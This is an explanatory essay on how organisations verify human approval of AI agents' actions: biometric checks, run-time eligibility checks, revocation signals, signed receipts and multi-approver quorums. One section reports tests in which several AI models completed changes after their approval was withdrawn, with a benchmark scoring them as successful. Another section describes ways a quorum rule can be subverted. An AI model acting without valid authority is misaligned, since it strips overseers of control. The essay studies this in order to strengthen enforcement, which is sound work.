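Intending to log in is still not the same as agreeing to pay the supplier. NIST no longer accepts a login method that asked people to compare a code on their phone with one on their computer and then tap "approve". The method made people more likely to approve without comparing, and attackers took advantage by sending request after request until someone tapped to make them stop. The same problem applies to approval screens. NIST now requires the user to carry the code from one device to the other, which shows that they are taking part in the login. A company could similarly make Omar type in the amount and the supplier's name. That would be evidence that he had read them, though not that he had looked into the supplier.

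The business software company Oracle announced in October 2026 that its Identity Assurance service can use biometrics to verify the identity and presence of a person who approves a sensitive action, such as releasing a payment. The announcement includes a disclaimer that it outlines Oracle's general product direction and is not a commitment. According to Oracle, an existing part of the service prompts users for a face scan at random intervals, such as every 7 to 14 days, and compares the scan with the face they enrolled. This can reveal that an employee has handed an account to someone else. Under the new plans, an application still has to connect the verified person to the requested operation and enforce the relevant permissions, according to Biometric Update's *Oracle plans biometric approval for AI agents, taps OpenAI for security testing*.

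The Human Approval and Presence Specification (HAPS) goes further by tying the check to one action. iProov, a company that sells face verification, published it in September 2026 as an experimental specification that others may implement with different kinds of proof. In October, iProov launched its own service, which works with Cerbos software that applies a company's access policies. When a policy requires human approval, the service shows the named approver the exact action the agent would take. If the approver agrees and completes a face check, the service issues a signed credential that works once and only for that action, so a payment can't go through if its amount or destination changes.

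For Emma's payment, this would be much better evidence than a login that Omar consented, but no better evidence that he was entitled to approve. iProov presents the credential as proof that the "right" person approved, but the service doesn't check whether the named approver has authority. If the company's policy wrongly names Omar for factory purchases, he will see the correct payment, pass the face check and receive a valid credential for a payment he has no authority to approve.

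iProov also argues that a face is something an agent can never have. Its chief technology officer, Forrest, told a conference that with only a passkey or password, nobody can know whether a person or an agent gave the authorization, as Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports. This is true of a password that an agent can read, and of any key that software can use unaided. It is much less convincing for a key that works only after a physical touch. Tempo's *Human authorization in agentic workflows* describes a company's internal system that relies on such a gesture, usually a tap on a laptop's fingerprint reader, and binds it to the specific change under review.

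An attacker can fool a face check by feeding recorded or synthetic video into the software in place of the camera's picture. NIST advises services to check the sensor and the device for signs of this. It also recommends that a biometric system accept fewer than 7 percent of impostors' attempts to fool the sensor with a fake. iProov claims strong resistance to deepfakes, but its announcement of the service includes no test results. NIST also requires an alternative to biometrics, which some approvers will need. Gervais warns that an easy alternative can remove the protection without anyone noticing, so the company has to decide which actions people may approve that way.

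### The duty in the EU AI Act

Article 26(2) of the EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not define how much of each is necessary, and it does not mention conflicts of interest or logins.

Support is the only item that matches none of the five conditions, because it is something the organisation owes the approver. It can sensibly be read to include enough time, access to the relevant information, and backing for a refusal. Omar could meet all five conditions and still lack support if he had 60 payments to approve before lunch.

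The duty concerns oversight of the whole system, so an organisation could not meet it just by assigning a qualified person to each approval. It would probably not cover Emma's purchasing agent, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary payments to suppliers. The list does include recruitment, assessing people's creditworthiness and managing critical infrastructure, so an agent that screens job applicants would normally be covered.

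For the uses on that list, the duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Article 26(2) does not yet bind organisations that deploy agents, but they can use it as a guide.

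### Choosing by role or by knowledge

Article 26(2) requires authority and competence in the same person, and an organisation may not have anyone with both. Suppose a coding agent proposes to delete a column from a customer database. The head of engineering has authority over the database but has not worked on it for years. The engineer who maintains it knows that the billing software still reads that column, but she is not on the list of approvers. If the system chooses approvers by role, the head of engineering may approve a change that stops the company from billing its customers.

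Choosing approvers by role has practical advantages. Software can read a role from the directory, and the requester has little influence over the result. Choosing by expertise would require a way to rank knowledge, and Emma or her agent could word a request so that it went to a friendly expert. A senior manager may also find it easier to refuse, can answer for the outcome, and may know things the expert does not, such as another team's plans for risky work the same night.

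AWS recommends pausing an agent only where human judgement changes the outcome, and giving reviewers enough context to decide. If a manager cannot assess the change, their approval delays it and records who approved it, but does not check whether the change is sound. Biometric Update's *iProov warns of accountability vacuum with rise of autonomous AI agents* lists a person with both authority and sufficient context for a real choice among iProov's requirements for effective oversight. AWS sells cloud services and iProov sells identity checks, and neither offers a measurement of how much context improves decisions.

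A better approval screen can give the manager some of the missing context. Gervais argues that the screen should take its critical details from the same description of the action that the system will carry out, and that an agent's assurance that the action is safe cannot replace them. For the database, such a screen would show which column the agent would delete, but not that the billing software depends on it, unless someone had recorded that. The company could give Nadia authority in an afternoon, but her knowledge took years to acquire, which is a good reason to extend authority, within narrow limits, to people who understand the work. The company might let Nadia approve only changes to this database that the team can reverse within an hour.

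The main difficulty is that people often understand a piece of work because they took part in it. If Nadia asked for the change or wrote the agent's instructions, she cannot approve it, however well she understands it. Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* describes AgentPass, a product from the security company Hypr that has a similar problem. AgentPass gives each agent a human supervisor, limits the agent to tools that the supervisor's role allows, and sends sensitive actions to the supervisor for approval with a passkey. The supervisor has authority and probably knows what the agent is doing, but may also be the person who gave it the task.

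A workable rule is to require authority and independence, then use knowledge to choose among the people who have both. If none of them understands the matter, the right response depends on the question. For a technical question, such as whether the deletion will break billing, the company should give limited authority to another engineer who knows the system and had no part in the request. A decision about the company's money, such as whether to spend $400,000 on equipment, should stay with a manager, who can ask an engineer for a written opinion first. Tsipursky suggests that approval screens let people ask a question or pass the decision to someone with different authority. With those options, the head of engineering could consult Nadia before deciding, or hand the decision to a qualified colleague, whose eligibility the system would have to check from the beginning.

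## Checking eligibility again when the action runs

Omar can be eligible when he approves Emma's payment but lose that eligibility before the money leaves the company. Approved payments often wait, for example until the bank's set hours for large transfers, until a second approver is available, or until somebody resumes the agent's saved run. In the meantime, Omar can change jobs, the agent can revise the payment, and the company can tighten its rules. Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use, in which software tests a condition, the condition changes, and the software acts as if it still held.

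The payment system can test Omar's eligibility at three points. A test when it routes the request saves time, because the request never reaches someone who could not approve it. But the request may sit in Omar's queue overnight, and by morning he may have declared an interest in the supplier. A second test, when Omar clicks "approve", catches the declared interest but misses whatever changes while the approved payment waits. A third test, when the payment runs, catches those later changes too, provided that the records show them. The third test matters most for protecting the money, but if the company relied on it alone, Omar might study the supplier for an hour before anyone found that he could not approve the payment.

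Checking eligibility when the action runs follows from complete mediation, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles, which requires a check on every access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to agents. It argues that a system should decide whether to allow each tool call as it happens, rather than rely on a broad credential the agent received at the start. The paper reviews 89 sources and lists run-time enforcement among the main remaining gaps.

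### The procedure at the enforcement point

When the agent's payment reaches the enforcement point, the system should take these steps in order:

1. **Load the approval.** The agent may pass along a reference number, but the enforcement point reads the approval itself from a store that the agent cannot change.
2. **Confirm that it covers this action.** The approval must match the payee, bank account and amount exactly, name the policy version that applies, and be unexpired and unused.
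3. **Query current records for the approver.** The system tests Omar's employment, authority, training and conflicts of interest again. It cannot repeat his login, so it checks that the recorded login was strong and recent when he decided, and that nobody has since reported his account as compromised.
4. **Run the separation rule again.** The set of people who shaped the payment may have grown since Omar approved it. For example, the staff register may now show that a second account, which edited the payment, also belongs to him.
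5. **Use up the approval and run the action as one indivisible step.** Either both happen or neither does.
6. **Record the result,** including which records the system read and when.
7. **Refuse if any record is unavailable.** This applies at every step. If the directory is down, the system does not know whether Omar is still an approver, so it holds the payment.

The second step would have prevented most of the failures that companies have documented. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 published security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In twelve, the product ran something that the approval did not cover, although nothing had changed since the approval. In the other five, the product still accepted an approval after the facts it depended on had changed, such as the content of an approved script. None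 of the 17 involved an approver who had lost a role, but this is weak evidence that such cases are rare, because people mostly run these products for themselves and thirteen of the advisories concern a single product.

Even an exact match between the approval and the payment may not be enough. Suppose the payment names the supplier by a customer number, and someone changes the bank account behind that number at 10:15. Omar is still eligible, nobody has withdrawn his approval, and the payment reads as before, but the money will go to an account he never saw. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, therefore treat withdrawal of an approval and a change in its target as two separate tests. They ran a coding agent in several sessions at once on a system that queues file changes for approval. In the one live run where the system released an approval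 after the file had changed, it checked the person, the file path, the type of operation and the permission, but not the file's current version, and so overwrote the newer content.

One run shows only that this can happen. Zhang and colleagues built 300 test cases to find out whether comparing versions would prevent it. The comparison blocked all 160 writes whose file had changed and allowed all 140 valid ones, while the system without it carried out all 300. They also explain that an expiry time cannot replace the comparison, because a short one cuts off careful reviewers and a long one leaves time for someone to change the file.

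A system can also tie an approval to too many facts. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, the rule bound each approval to the whole record, so a change to a field the agent had never read caused three or four refusals for each AI model. A company has to decide which facts Omar relied on, which include the supplier's bank account but probably not its fax number.

A policy change is harder to judge. Suppose that at 10:10 the company starts to require two approvers for payments above $250,000. In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler and colleagues fix the policy version when a workflow starts, so Emma's payment would go through under the old rule. The same rule then applies throughout the workflow, and an auditor can later reconstruct the decision. Santos-Grueiro treats a tightened policy as another change that can remove authority, so the payment would have to wait for a second approver. Waiting is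 the better default for a payment that the company cannot recover, because companies often tighten a rule after discovering a fraud. To avoid repeat approvals after every small edit, the system can compare only the parts of the policy that govern this payment.

### One approval must meet every condition

Steps 2 and 3 can give the wrong result if the system checks them against different approvals. Suppose Li approved the payment when it was $380,000. The agent then raised it to $400,000, and Omar approved the new amount but later lost his role. A badly designed system might look for any approval of $400,000 and find Omar's, then look for any approval of the payment by an eligible person and find Li's. Both checks would pass, even though no eligible person has approved $400,000.

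Santos-Grueiro calls this mistake "evidence pooling" and prevents it by requiring a single approval to satisfy every condition on its own. A machine-checked proof confirms that the rule works in a model of the system, assuming the services that supply the records are honest. The mistake has appeared only in tests that Santos-Grueiro constructed. Under the same rule, if Li had also approved $400,000, the payment could go ahead on Li's approval, whatever had happened to Omar's.

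### Why the last step must be indivisible

A system that checks the approval and then makes the payment as two separate operations leaves a small gap between them. Omar could withdraw his approval in that gap, or two copies of the agent could both find the approval unused and pay the supplier twice. If the approval and the payment record are in the same database, the system can close the gap by marking the approval as used and releasing the payment in one transaction, which either succeeds completely or changes nothing.

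Often one service holds the approvals and another carries out the action. Santos-Grueiro handles this with a reservation, a short-lived permission that can be used once, for one exact action. The approval service issues the reservation only if the approval is still valid, and the second service uses it up in the same transaction that makes the change.

Santos-Grueiro compared this reservation with simpler arrangements in 300 requests to change a ticket (a record in a service system). Checking only that the ticket was unchanged let through every request whose approval was no longer valid. Rereading the approval just before the change stopped requests whose approval was already invalid, but not those whose approval became invalid between the rereading and the change. The reservation stopped both kinds, and all the arrangements let valid requests through. The results were the same in every repetition,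 as expected when fixed rules rather than the AI model decide the outcome.

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a design in which an approval covers the exact contents of the file that will run. An earlier version blocked 77.8 percent of attempts to reuse an approval, and making approvals single-use raised this to 100 percent.

A company cannot include its bank in a database transaction. If the connection fails after the payment system sends an instruction, the company may not know whether the bank received it. Bindschaedler and colleagues would have the system record the decision first and attach a key derived from that record to the instruction. If the system resends the instruction, the bank can recognise the key and ignore the duplicate. This works only if the bank supports such keys. If the action went through but its record is missing, their design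 blocks further actions on the same target or requests a new review.

These checks take little time. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the whole path from the first check to the completed change typically took between 47 and 57 milliseconds. People take minutes or hours to approve a payment, so the delay is no reason to skip the check. A more serious problem is that payments stop when the directory is unavailable. The system should therefore distinguish between failing to read an approver's record, in which case it can try again after the outage, and finding that the approver has lost the role, in which case somebody else has to approve.

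### Leaving the check to the agent

A simpler arrangement would be to tell the agent to confirm that its approval still holds before it acts. Santos-Grueiro tested this on five AI models with 18 office and software tasks. The instructions allowed the agent to make a change only while the approval and the conditions it was given under still held. Partway through, the person or service in charge withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. In different runs, the agent received no signal, received a notice of the change, or had a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows in how many runs the agent completed the task without valid authority.

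| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some of the requests. The first column is partly unfair to the models, since in 22 of the 36 runs nothing they could read would have revealed the change. In the other 14, their ordinary tools would have shown it, but GPT-5.6 Sol still completed 8 without authority and Gemma completed 13. The status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol a great deal because the model used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs. The other models did so much less often.

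Notices work for the stronger models, and a company should send them. But they cannot replace the check when the action runs, because someone may withdraw an approval after the agent last looks. Jing likewise found that instructing models to seek approval did not enforce the rule.

When an enforcement point made the check instead, no unauthorized change went through. This was guaranteed, because the enforcement point and the scoring applied the same rule. The agents' behavior after a refusal is more informative. In a separate test, agents were asked to fix bugs in software and publish the result, but lost permission to publish to the live version. In eleven of twelve such runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet, the agent followed its instructions and published to a test version, for which it had separate permission. In the other run, it stopped. A refusal therefore need not waste the agent's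 work if the company has given it a permitted alternative.

The usual way of measuring agents misses the problem. Santos-Grueiro added withdrawn permissions to three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a common test of agents. When the permission was withdrawn just before the change and there was no enforcement point, four of the models made the forbidden change every time. The official scoring gave them full marks because it checks only the final state of the database. The same four models never made the change in runs where a status query showed the withdrawal.

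### The exposure window

Even a check at the right moment can give the wrong answer if the records are out of date. Suppose events go as follows:

- 10:00: Omar approves the payment.
- 10:20: Omar loses his role.
- 10:30: The payment runs.
- 10:40: The directory shows that Omar has lost his role.

At 10:30 the enforcement point queries the directory as required, finds Omar still listed as an approver, and releases the money. The second check makes no difference here. If the directory had stopped listing him at 10:21, the second check would have stopped the payment, but a system that relied on the 10:00 check would still have paid.

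The exposure window is the longest time after Omar loses his role during which a payment could still run on his authority. Three delays add up to it. The directory goes on listing him for a time d, the update delay. If the enforcement point keeps its own copy of the directory to save time, it may have made that copy just before the update, and will go on using it for the cache lifetime c. Finally, a check that passes at the last moment of the copy's life allows a payment that runs later, after a gap g. The window is therefore at most

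W = d + c + g.

The table applies this to Omar, who loses his role at 10:20.

| Arrangement | d | c | g | Latest time a payment could run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check after the decision; payments wait up to 30 minutes | 20 min | 0 | 30 min | 11:10 |
| Check one minute before payment, from a copy up to 5 minutes old | 20 min | 5 min | 1 min | 10:46 |
| Check in the same step as the payment, directly from the directory | 20 min | 0 | 0 | 10:40 |
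| The same, with the directory updated within a minute | 1 min | 0 | 0 | 10:21 |

The first row runs past 11:00 because Omar could approve another payment at 10:39, when the directory still lists him, and that payment could then wait half an hour.

Reservations bring g nearly to zero. Santos-Grueiro shows that after the approval behind it is withdrawn, a reservation can remain valid until it expires, plus a small allowance for clocks that disagree. A reservation's lifetime can be very short. On cloud machines, with sixteen programs changing separate items at once, more than 99 percent of the changes finished within a limit of 300 milliseconds, and about 96 percent within 100. The tests covered withdrawals during a live reservation only in a simulation.

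Once g is below a second, a company gains almost nothing by reducing it further. The 20 minutes in Omar's case come from the time a manager's decision takes to reach the directory, so the company should work on that delay first. It can also make approvals expire after, say, 15 minutes. Omar's 10:00 approval would then have expired by 10:30, whatever the directory shows, but one he gives at 10:25, after losing the role, would not.

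### Revocation signals

Most companies record a person's role in one system and use it in many others, so when the role changes, the other systems need the update. Several standards let systems send such updates without waiting for the next query.

SCIM, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, is a standard way for one system to create, change and deactivate accounts in another. When the personnel department moves Omar, the company's identity system can send the payment system a SCIM message that removes him from the group of approvers. This shortens d. SCIM defines the format of the message but doesn't require anyone to send it promptly. If the identity system sends changes in batches every 40 minutes, the window can still be 40 minutes.

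The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets a system subscribe to a stream of signed messages that report urgent account and login events as they happen. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines some of these events, including the end of a login session and a change in the facts that a login token states about a person, such as a role. When the payment system receives an event about Omar, it can discard its stored copy of his record, which brings c close to zero for him without a directory query for every payment.

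A signal can also start work that a query cannot. When the payment system receives a signal at 10:21 that Omar has lost his role, it can hold every payment he has approved that has not yet run. Li then has time to review them before the bank's next deadline, and nobody finds out at the last minute that a payment has failed its check.

None of this helps until someone enters the change. If Omar's manager removes his authority in a meeting at 10:20 and tells the personnel department the next morning, the directory still lists that authority for most of a day. Networks also lose messages, so the enforcement point should still query the directory for large payments and treat a long gap in messages from the sender as a fault.

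### Whether an approval outlives the approver's role

Even if the directory had updated immediately and showed Omar's move at 10:30, the system would still need a rule for the approval he gave at 10:00, when he was entitled to give it.

Organisations normally honour what their officials decided while in office. A contract that a director signs on Friday does not lapse when the director retires on Monday. Omar had full authority when he studied the supplier, and his move to another department is not new information about the supplier. Cancelling approvals when the approver moves can also make review worse. If a reorganisation moves 40 managers on one day, every payment they approved that has not yet run goes back into a queue. Their successors, who know less about those suppliers, may approve the whole queue without reading it.

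On the other hand, unlike a signed contract, Emma's payment is not yet complete, and someone should be able to stop it until it is. If the supplier's invoice is found at 10:25 to be a forgery, the company would expect Omar to withdraw his approval. But he may no longer hear about such things or have access to the system, in which case nobody with authority is responsible for the payment when the money leaves.

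The disagreement is about whether an approval is a finding, which stays true, or a permission, which someone must remain accountable for until the action is done. The answer "both" is unhelpful for a payment system, but the reason Omar left usually shows which description fits.

There is a strong case for letting the approval stand after a routine transfer, because nothing casts doubt on Omar's judgement and his successor can take over the power to cancel. The company could let his approvals stand until they expire and send his successor a list of them. For a payment as large as Emma's, which the company may be unable to recover, it is still worth asking Li, because a second look takes minutes.

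Dismissal for cause is different because it raises doubts about approvals the person has already given. If the company dismisses Omar at 10:20 for taking money from suppliers, his 10:00 approval is suspect even though he held the role when he gave it. The company should hold every pending payment he approved and review recent ones that have already gone out.

If Omar's account was compromised, he may not have approved the payment at all. If the intruder could have got in as early as 9:30, the system should cancel every approval made from the account since then, regardless of when the company closed the account. Omar may have done nothing wrong and may still hold his role. Once he has a secure login, he can review the payments again and approve those he meant to.

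A directory often records only that a role has ended, and the personnel department may have good reason not to publish why. The department could attach an instruction to the change, such as "pending approvals stand" or "hold pending approvals". If there is no instruction, the system should hold pending approvals, because it cannot rule out the two serious cases.

The technical designs leave this choice to the organisation. Santos-Grueiro's guarantee covers only the facts listed in the policy, so if the policy does not require the approver to hold the role when the action runs, even a check that works correctly will release Emma's payment at 10:30. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the system rechecks a reviewer's credentials only when it reuses an old decision for a new, equivalent action. It then needs proof that the credentials are still valid, a statement of validity that covers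 the time of reuse, or a fresh check that nobody has withdrawn them. This stricter treatment makes sense because the reviewer never decided on the new action. In their traces, such reuse could have avoided 0.9 percent of code reviews and 72 percent of reviews of writing suggestions. None of the traces included the reviewers' credentials, so nobody knows how many of those old decisions would have passed the credential check.

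### Signed receipts

The enforcement point described so far reads approvals from the company's own store. An outside party, such as a bank or an auditor, may not trust that store, since whoever runs it could alter it. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a signed receipt that others can check for themselves. It is an Internet-Draft, a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Schrock, from the company EMILIA Protocol, submitted it as an individual, and the IETF has not endorsed it. The version described here is revision 11, dated 9 August 2026.

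Each approver has a signing key that the approval system's operator does not hold, so the operator cannot forge an approval. An approver directory links each key to an approver. When an agent proposes a payment, the system computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail of the payment changes. Omar's device shows him the payment and signs a statement containing that hash, the agent's name, the system that will carry out the payment, an expiry time and a random number that prevents reuse. In Schrock's example of a $2.4 million transfer, the request expires after 15 minutes.

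The statement also contains a hash of the policy, so an approval given under one version cannot satisfy a requirement under another, even if the policy keeps its name. This is stricter than comparing only the relevant clauses, and even correcting a spelling mistake in the policy could force Omar to sign again.

Schrock's draft bars the initiator of an action from approving it, and defines the initiator as whatever proposes the action, typically an AI agent. The rule therefore doesn't stop Emma from approving her own request unless the company also applies it to the person the agent works for.

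The receipt depends on the directory in two ways. It proves that a certain key signed the payment, but only the directory links that key to Omar, and whoever runs the directory vouches for the link. And the receipt doesn't show whether Omar's status has changed since. Schrock states that someone who checks a receipt offline, using only the receipt, the public keys and a published log, cannot tell whether anyone has revoked the approver's authority. An offline check also cannot establish that no other system has already used the approval.

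Omar's 10:00 receipt would therefore pass an offline check at 10:30, and again five years later. An auditor needs this to confirm what Omar signed. Before releasing money, a payment system must also query current records to check whether Omar may still approve. For this reason, Schrock describes the receipt as evidence and leaves the decision to the system that grants the authority.

*Binding Named-Human Authorization Evidence into Agent-Action Records* (Schrock, 2026), a companion draft, covers logs and permits that refer to a receipt. A field that only states that a person approved does not count as evidence, and where a policy requires approval, a missing receipt counts as no approval. Including a receipt in a newer record must not postpone its expiry. If the payment system writes a log entry at 10:30 that contains Omar's approval from 10:00, the approval still expires at its original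 time.

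## Requiring more than one approver

A receipt can prove that Omar approved Emma's payment, but the company is still at risk if Omar is dishonest or believes a forged invoice. The company could require a second approver for payments above $250,000, so that one person's mistake or dishonesty is not enough to release the money.

Control AC-3(2) in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of controls for US federal agencies that many companies also use, requires two authorized individuals to approve a command before it runs. NIST calls this dual authorization or two-person control, and its purpose is to reduce the risk from insiders. Each organization decides which commands need it. Dual authorization is the k = 2 case of a k-of-n rule, under which the company lists n approvers and at least k of them must agree.

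AC-3(2) does not specify whether the requester can be one of the two approvers. If Omar requests a payment, his approval and Li's would satisfy the wording, although only Li has checked his request. To get two independent approvals, the company has to keep the earlier rule that no one who shaped the payment may approve it (A ∩ C = ∅) and change the second condition to require at least k people in A.

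### Two signatures from one person

*Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) extends the signed receipt to several approvers. Like the drafts on receipts, it has no IETF endorsement. The company's policy sets how many approvals a payment needs, who may give them and in which role. Each approver signs separately. Before the payment runs, the enforcement point checks that every signature is valid and covers exactly this payment, that every signer is on the list, and that enough of them signed within a set time of the first signature (15 minutes by default). If any signature is invalid or the set is incomplete, the payment is not authorized.

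Two further checks test whether the signers are different people. One compares their names with each other and with the initiator's. The other compares their keys, because somebody could register a single security key under two names and sign twice. A company can switch off the comparison of approvers' names, but not the comparison of keys. Neither check catches a person who has two names in the directory and a separate key for each. Schrock leaves that case to whoever enrols the approvers, so the company still needs its staff register to catch it.

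Some companies instead split a cryptographic key into three shares, any two of which can rebuild it and release a payment. This proves that somebody combined two shares, but not that two people looked at the payment, since one person could have collected both. Schrock therefore forbids describing such a scheme as approval by a quorum.

### Who controls the approvers' accounts

Suppose Omar, Li and a new third approver, Sara, each have their own account and key, but an IT administrator can reset any employee's login. The administrator registers new keys for Omar and Li, signs in as each of them, and approves the payment twice. These approvals satisfy the 2-of-3 rule because they come from different accounts with different keys, even though one person released the money.

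*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) proposes a method for finding such weaknesses. The analyst chooses one action, such as this payment, and lists every way it could happen, including the normal route, account recovery, software updates and overrides. For each route, the analyst notes which "trust domains" have to cooperate. A trust domain is everything that shares a point of control, such as a common administrator or recovery method. The analyst then discards any group of domains that contains a smaller group able to do the same thing. This leaves the smallest groups that can make the payment happen.

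One example is a payment that needs approval from two of three approvers. If the approvers share credential recovery, a single domain can supply both approvals. If each approver controls their own credentials and a separate domain releases the money, the payment requires two approvers and the releasing domain. The voting rule is the same in both cases, so counting the approvers would not reveal the difference.

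The method also covers anyone who can change the rule. At Bashi AI, the script that set the number of required approvals to zero would also have worked if the rule had required five. Wu and colleagues found a milder case in a protocol from Havenlon, the security company where they work. The normal route needs five domains, but a route that replaces a certificate needs only three.

Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and its payment examples are constructed rather than drawn from real companies. The results also depend on the analyst's list, so they will miss any recovery route left off it. The exercise is still worth doing because it points to specific repairs. The company could require two administrators to reset an approver's login or change the approval rule. It could also bar a newly reset account from approving large payments for a day and notify the account's owner through another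 channel.

### Two people, one mistake

Two honest people with secure accounts can still miss the same error. Omar and Li may both read the agent's summary without opening the invoice, or Li may see that Omar has approved and assume that he checked the bank details. A second approver helps less the more often both approvers miss the same errors.

Let q be the probability that an approver misses a given error. If each of two approvers has q = 0.2 and they miss errors independently, both miss it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Now let β be the share of each one's misses that come from a cause affecting both. The probability that both miss the error is then approximately

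P = βq + ((1 − β)q)².

The first term covers misses with a shared cause, and the second covers two separate misses that coincide. With β = 0.3, this gives 0.06 + 0.14² = 0.0796, about twice the figure for independent approvers. Reliability engineers use a similar calculation for backup machines that can fail together.

The formula assumes that both approvers have the same q, that a shared cause always makes both of them miss the error, that their other misses are independent, and that one refusal stops the payment. It is approximate because independent misses matter only when no shared cause is present. Correcting for this gives 0.081. The inputs are illustrative, since real error rates depend on the task and the reviewer.

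For more approvers, the exponent 2 becomes the number who must agree:

| Approvers who must all agree | No shared causes | 10 percent of misses shared | 30 percent of misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.052 | 0.080 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.026 | 0.063 |

If 30 percent of misses have a shared cause, adding approvers cannot bring the combined miss rate below 0.06. With two approvers, reducing that share to 10 percent lowers the rate more than adding a third approver does.

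One way to reduce them is to choose approvers who know different things. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, guidance on approving changes to agents themselves, calls for both a technical lead and a business owner when a change gives an agent more autonomy. Each approver should still judge the whole payment, using different evidence. Omar might telephone the supplier while Li compares the invoice with the original order. If Omar instead checks only the bank details and Li checks only whether the factory needs the equipment, a wrong account number gets through whenever Omar misses it, which is 20 percent of the time.

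A second approver can also make the first less careful. Schrock warns that in a larger group, nobody may feel responsible for the decision. Suppose that each approver relies on the other and now misses 40 percent of errors instead of 20. With β still at 0.3, the pair misses about 0.12 + 0.28², or 20 percent, which is no better than one careful approver who misses 20 percent alone. Schrock suggests recording when each approver first saw the request and when they signed. A signature two seconds after the request appeared is evidence that the approver didn't review it, but a long gap doesn't prove that they did, because they may have been doing something else.

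It is less clear whether the second approver should see the first one's decision. Schrock recommends showing it for high-value payments that approvers sign in a fixed order, partly because dishonest software could otherwise show each approver a different version of the payment. But Li may then defer to Omar, which raises β. If they can sign in any order, the company can avoid most of this conflict by showing both the same payment and evidence, and revealing their decisions only after both have answered. In a fixed order, Li knows that Omar agreed because the request would not otherwise have reached her.

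Schrock's latest revision strengthens the fixed order: each approver now signs a fingerprint of the previous approver's complete signature. In earlier versions, approvers could sign in reverse and present the signatures as if they had signed in order. The new link shows that Li's signature depends on Omar's, but not that she read his decision or thought about her own.

The company must also decide what happens after a refusal under a 2-of-3 rule. If Omar refuses and Emma can ask Sara instead, a bad payment goes through whenever at least two of the three would miss the error. If each approver independently misses it with probability q = 0.2, the probability of that is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, more than twice the 0.04 for two approvers whose refusals are final. Sara should be able to replace Omar when he is absent, but if he has refused, somebody should deal with his reasons first.

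### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires more than one person only for matches from high-risk remote biometric identification systems, such as camera networks that recognise faces. Under *Article 14*, paragraph 5, at least two people must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. They need the same competence, training and authority as other overseers under the Act. The rule will apply from December 2027.

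According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, part of the Act's preamble, the two people may work for different organisations, and one of them may be the system's operator. So an operator who runs a search can confirm the match and ask one colleague to do the same. This is a reasonable way to catch a machine's error, since both people compare the faces. It gives much less protection against an operator who wants a false match, because only the colleague is independent. Automatic log entries for the two verifications could be sufficient under the recital, but they would not show whether the colleague had examined the faces or just agreed with the operator.

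The requirement has a broad exception for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, and does not apply to them where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies are among the most obvious users of the systems the requirement covers, so much of its effect will depend on how often lawmakers use the exception.

### Finding enough people

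Each additional approval required makes it more likely that too few approvers are available. Suppose the company can reach each of its three approvers 80 percent of the time, and their absences are independent. It can reach at least one of them 99.2 percent of the time, but at least two only 89.6 percent of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³). If Omar requested the payment, the separation rule bars him from approving it, so the company needs both Li and Sara, and it can reach both only 64 percent of the time (0.8²). A fourth approver would bring that back to 89.6 percent.

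Approvers are often away at the same time, for instance on public holidays. If all three were always away at the same times, the 89.6 and 64 percent figures would both become 80 percent.

These figures assume that the rules leave enough people to ask. The computer scientists Qihua Wang and Ninghui Li studied this condition under the name workflow satisfiability. A workflow is satisfiable if at least one assignment of people to its steps obeys every rule. Suppose that nobody may take two steps on the same payment, and that the company has authorized these people:

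- **Request:** Emma or Omar
- **Approve (two people):** Omar, Li or Sara
- **Release the money at the bank:** Li

When Emma requests a payment, Omar and Sara can approve it and Li can release it. When Omar requests one, Li has to release it, which leaves only Sara to approve, but the rule requires two approvers. The payment cannot go ahead even when everyone is available, although each rule looks sensible by itself. Schrock's draft requires the list of approvers to contain enough different people, but this list would pass because it has three names. The company has to test all the steps together. Like checking a static rule, this can be slow in general because the problem is NP-complete, but four steps and twelve employees give at most 20,736 assignments to try.

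Resiliency, the other property that Wang and Ninghui Li defined, means that the workflow can still finish when up to a given number of people are absent. Only Li can release Emma's payments, so they can't go through when Li is away. If the company also authorizes Tom, the treasurer, to release payments, a payment can still go through when any one of Omar, Li, Sara and Tom is away at the time of Emma's request.

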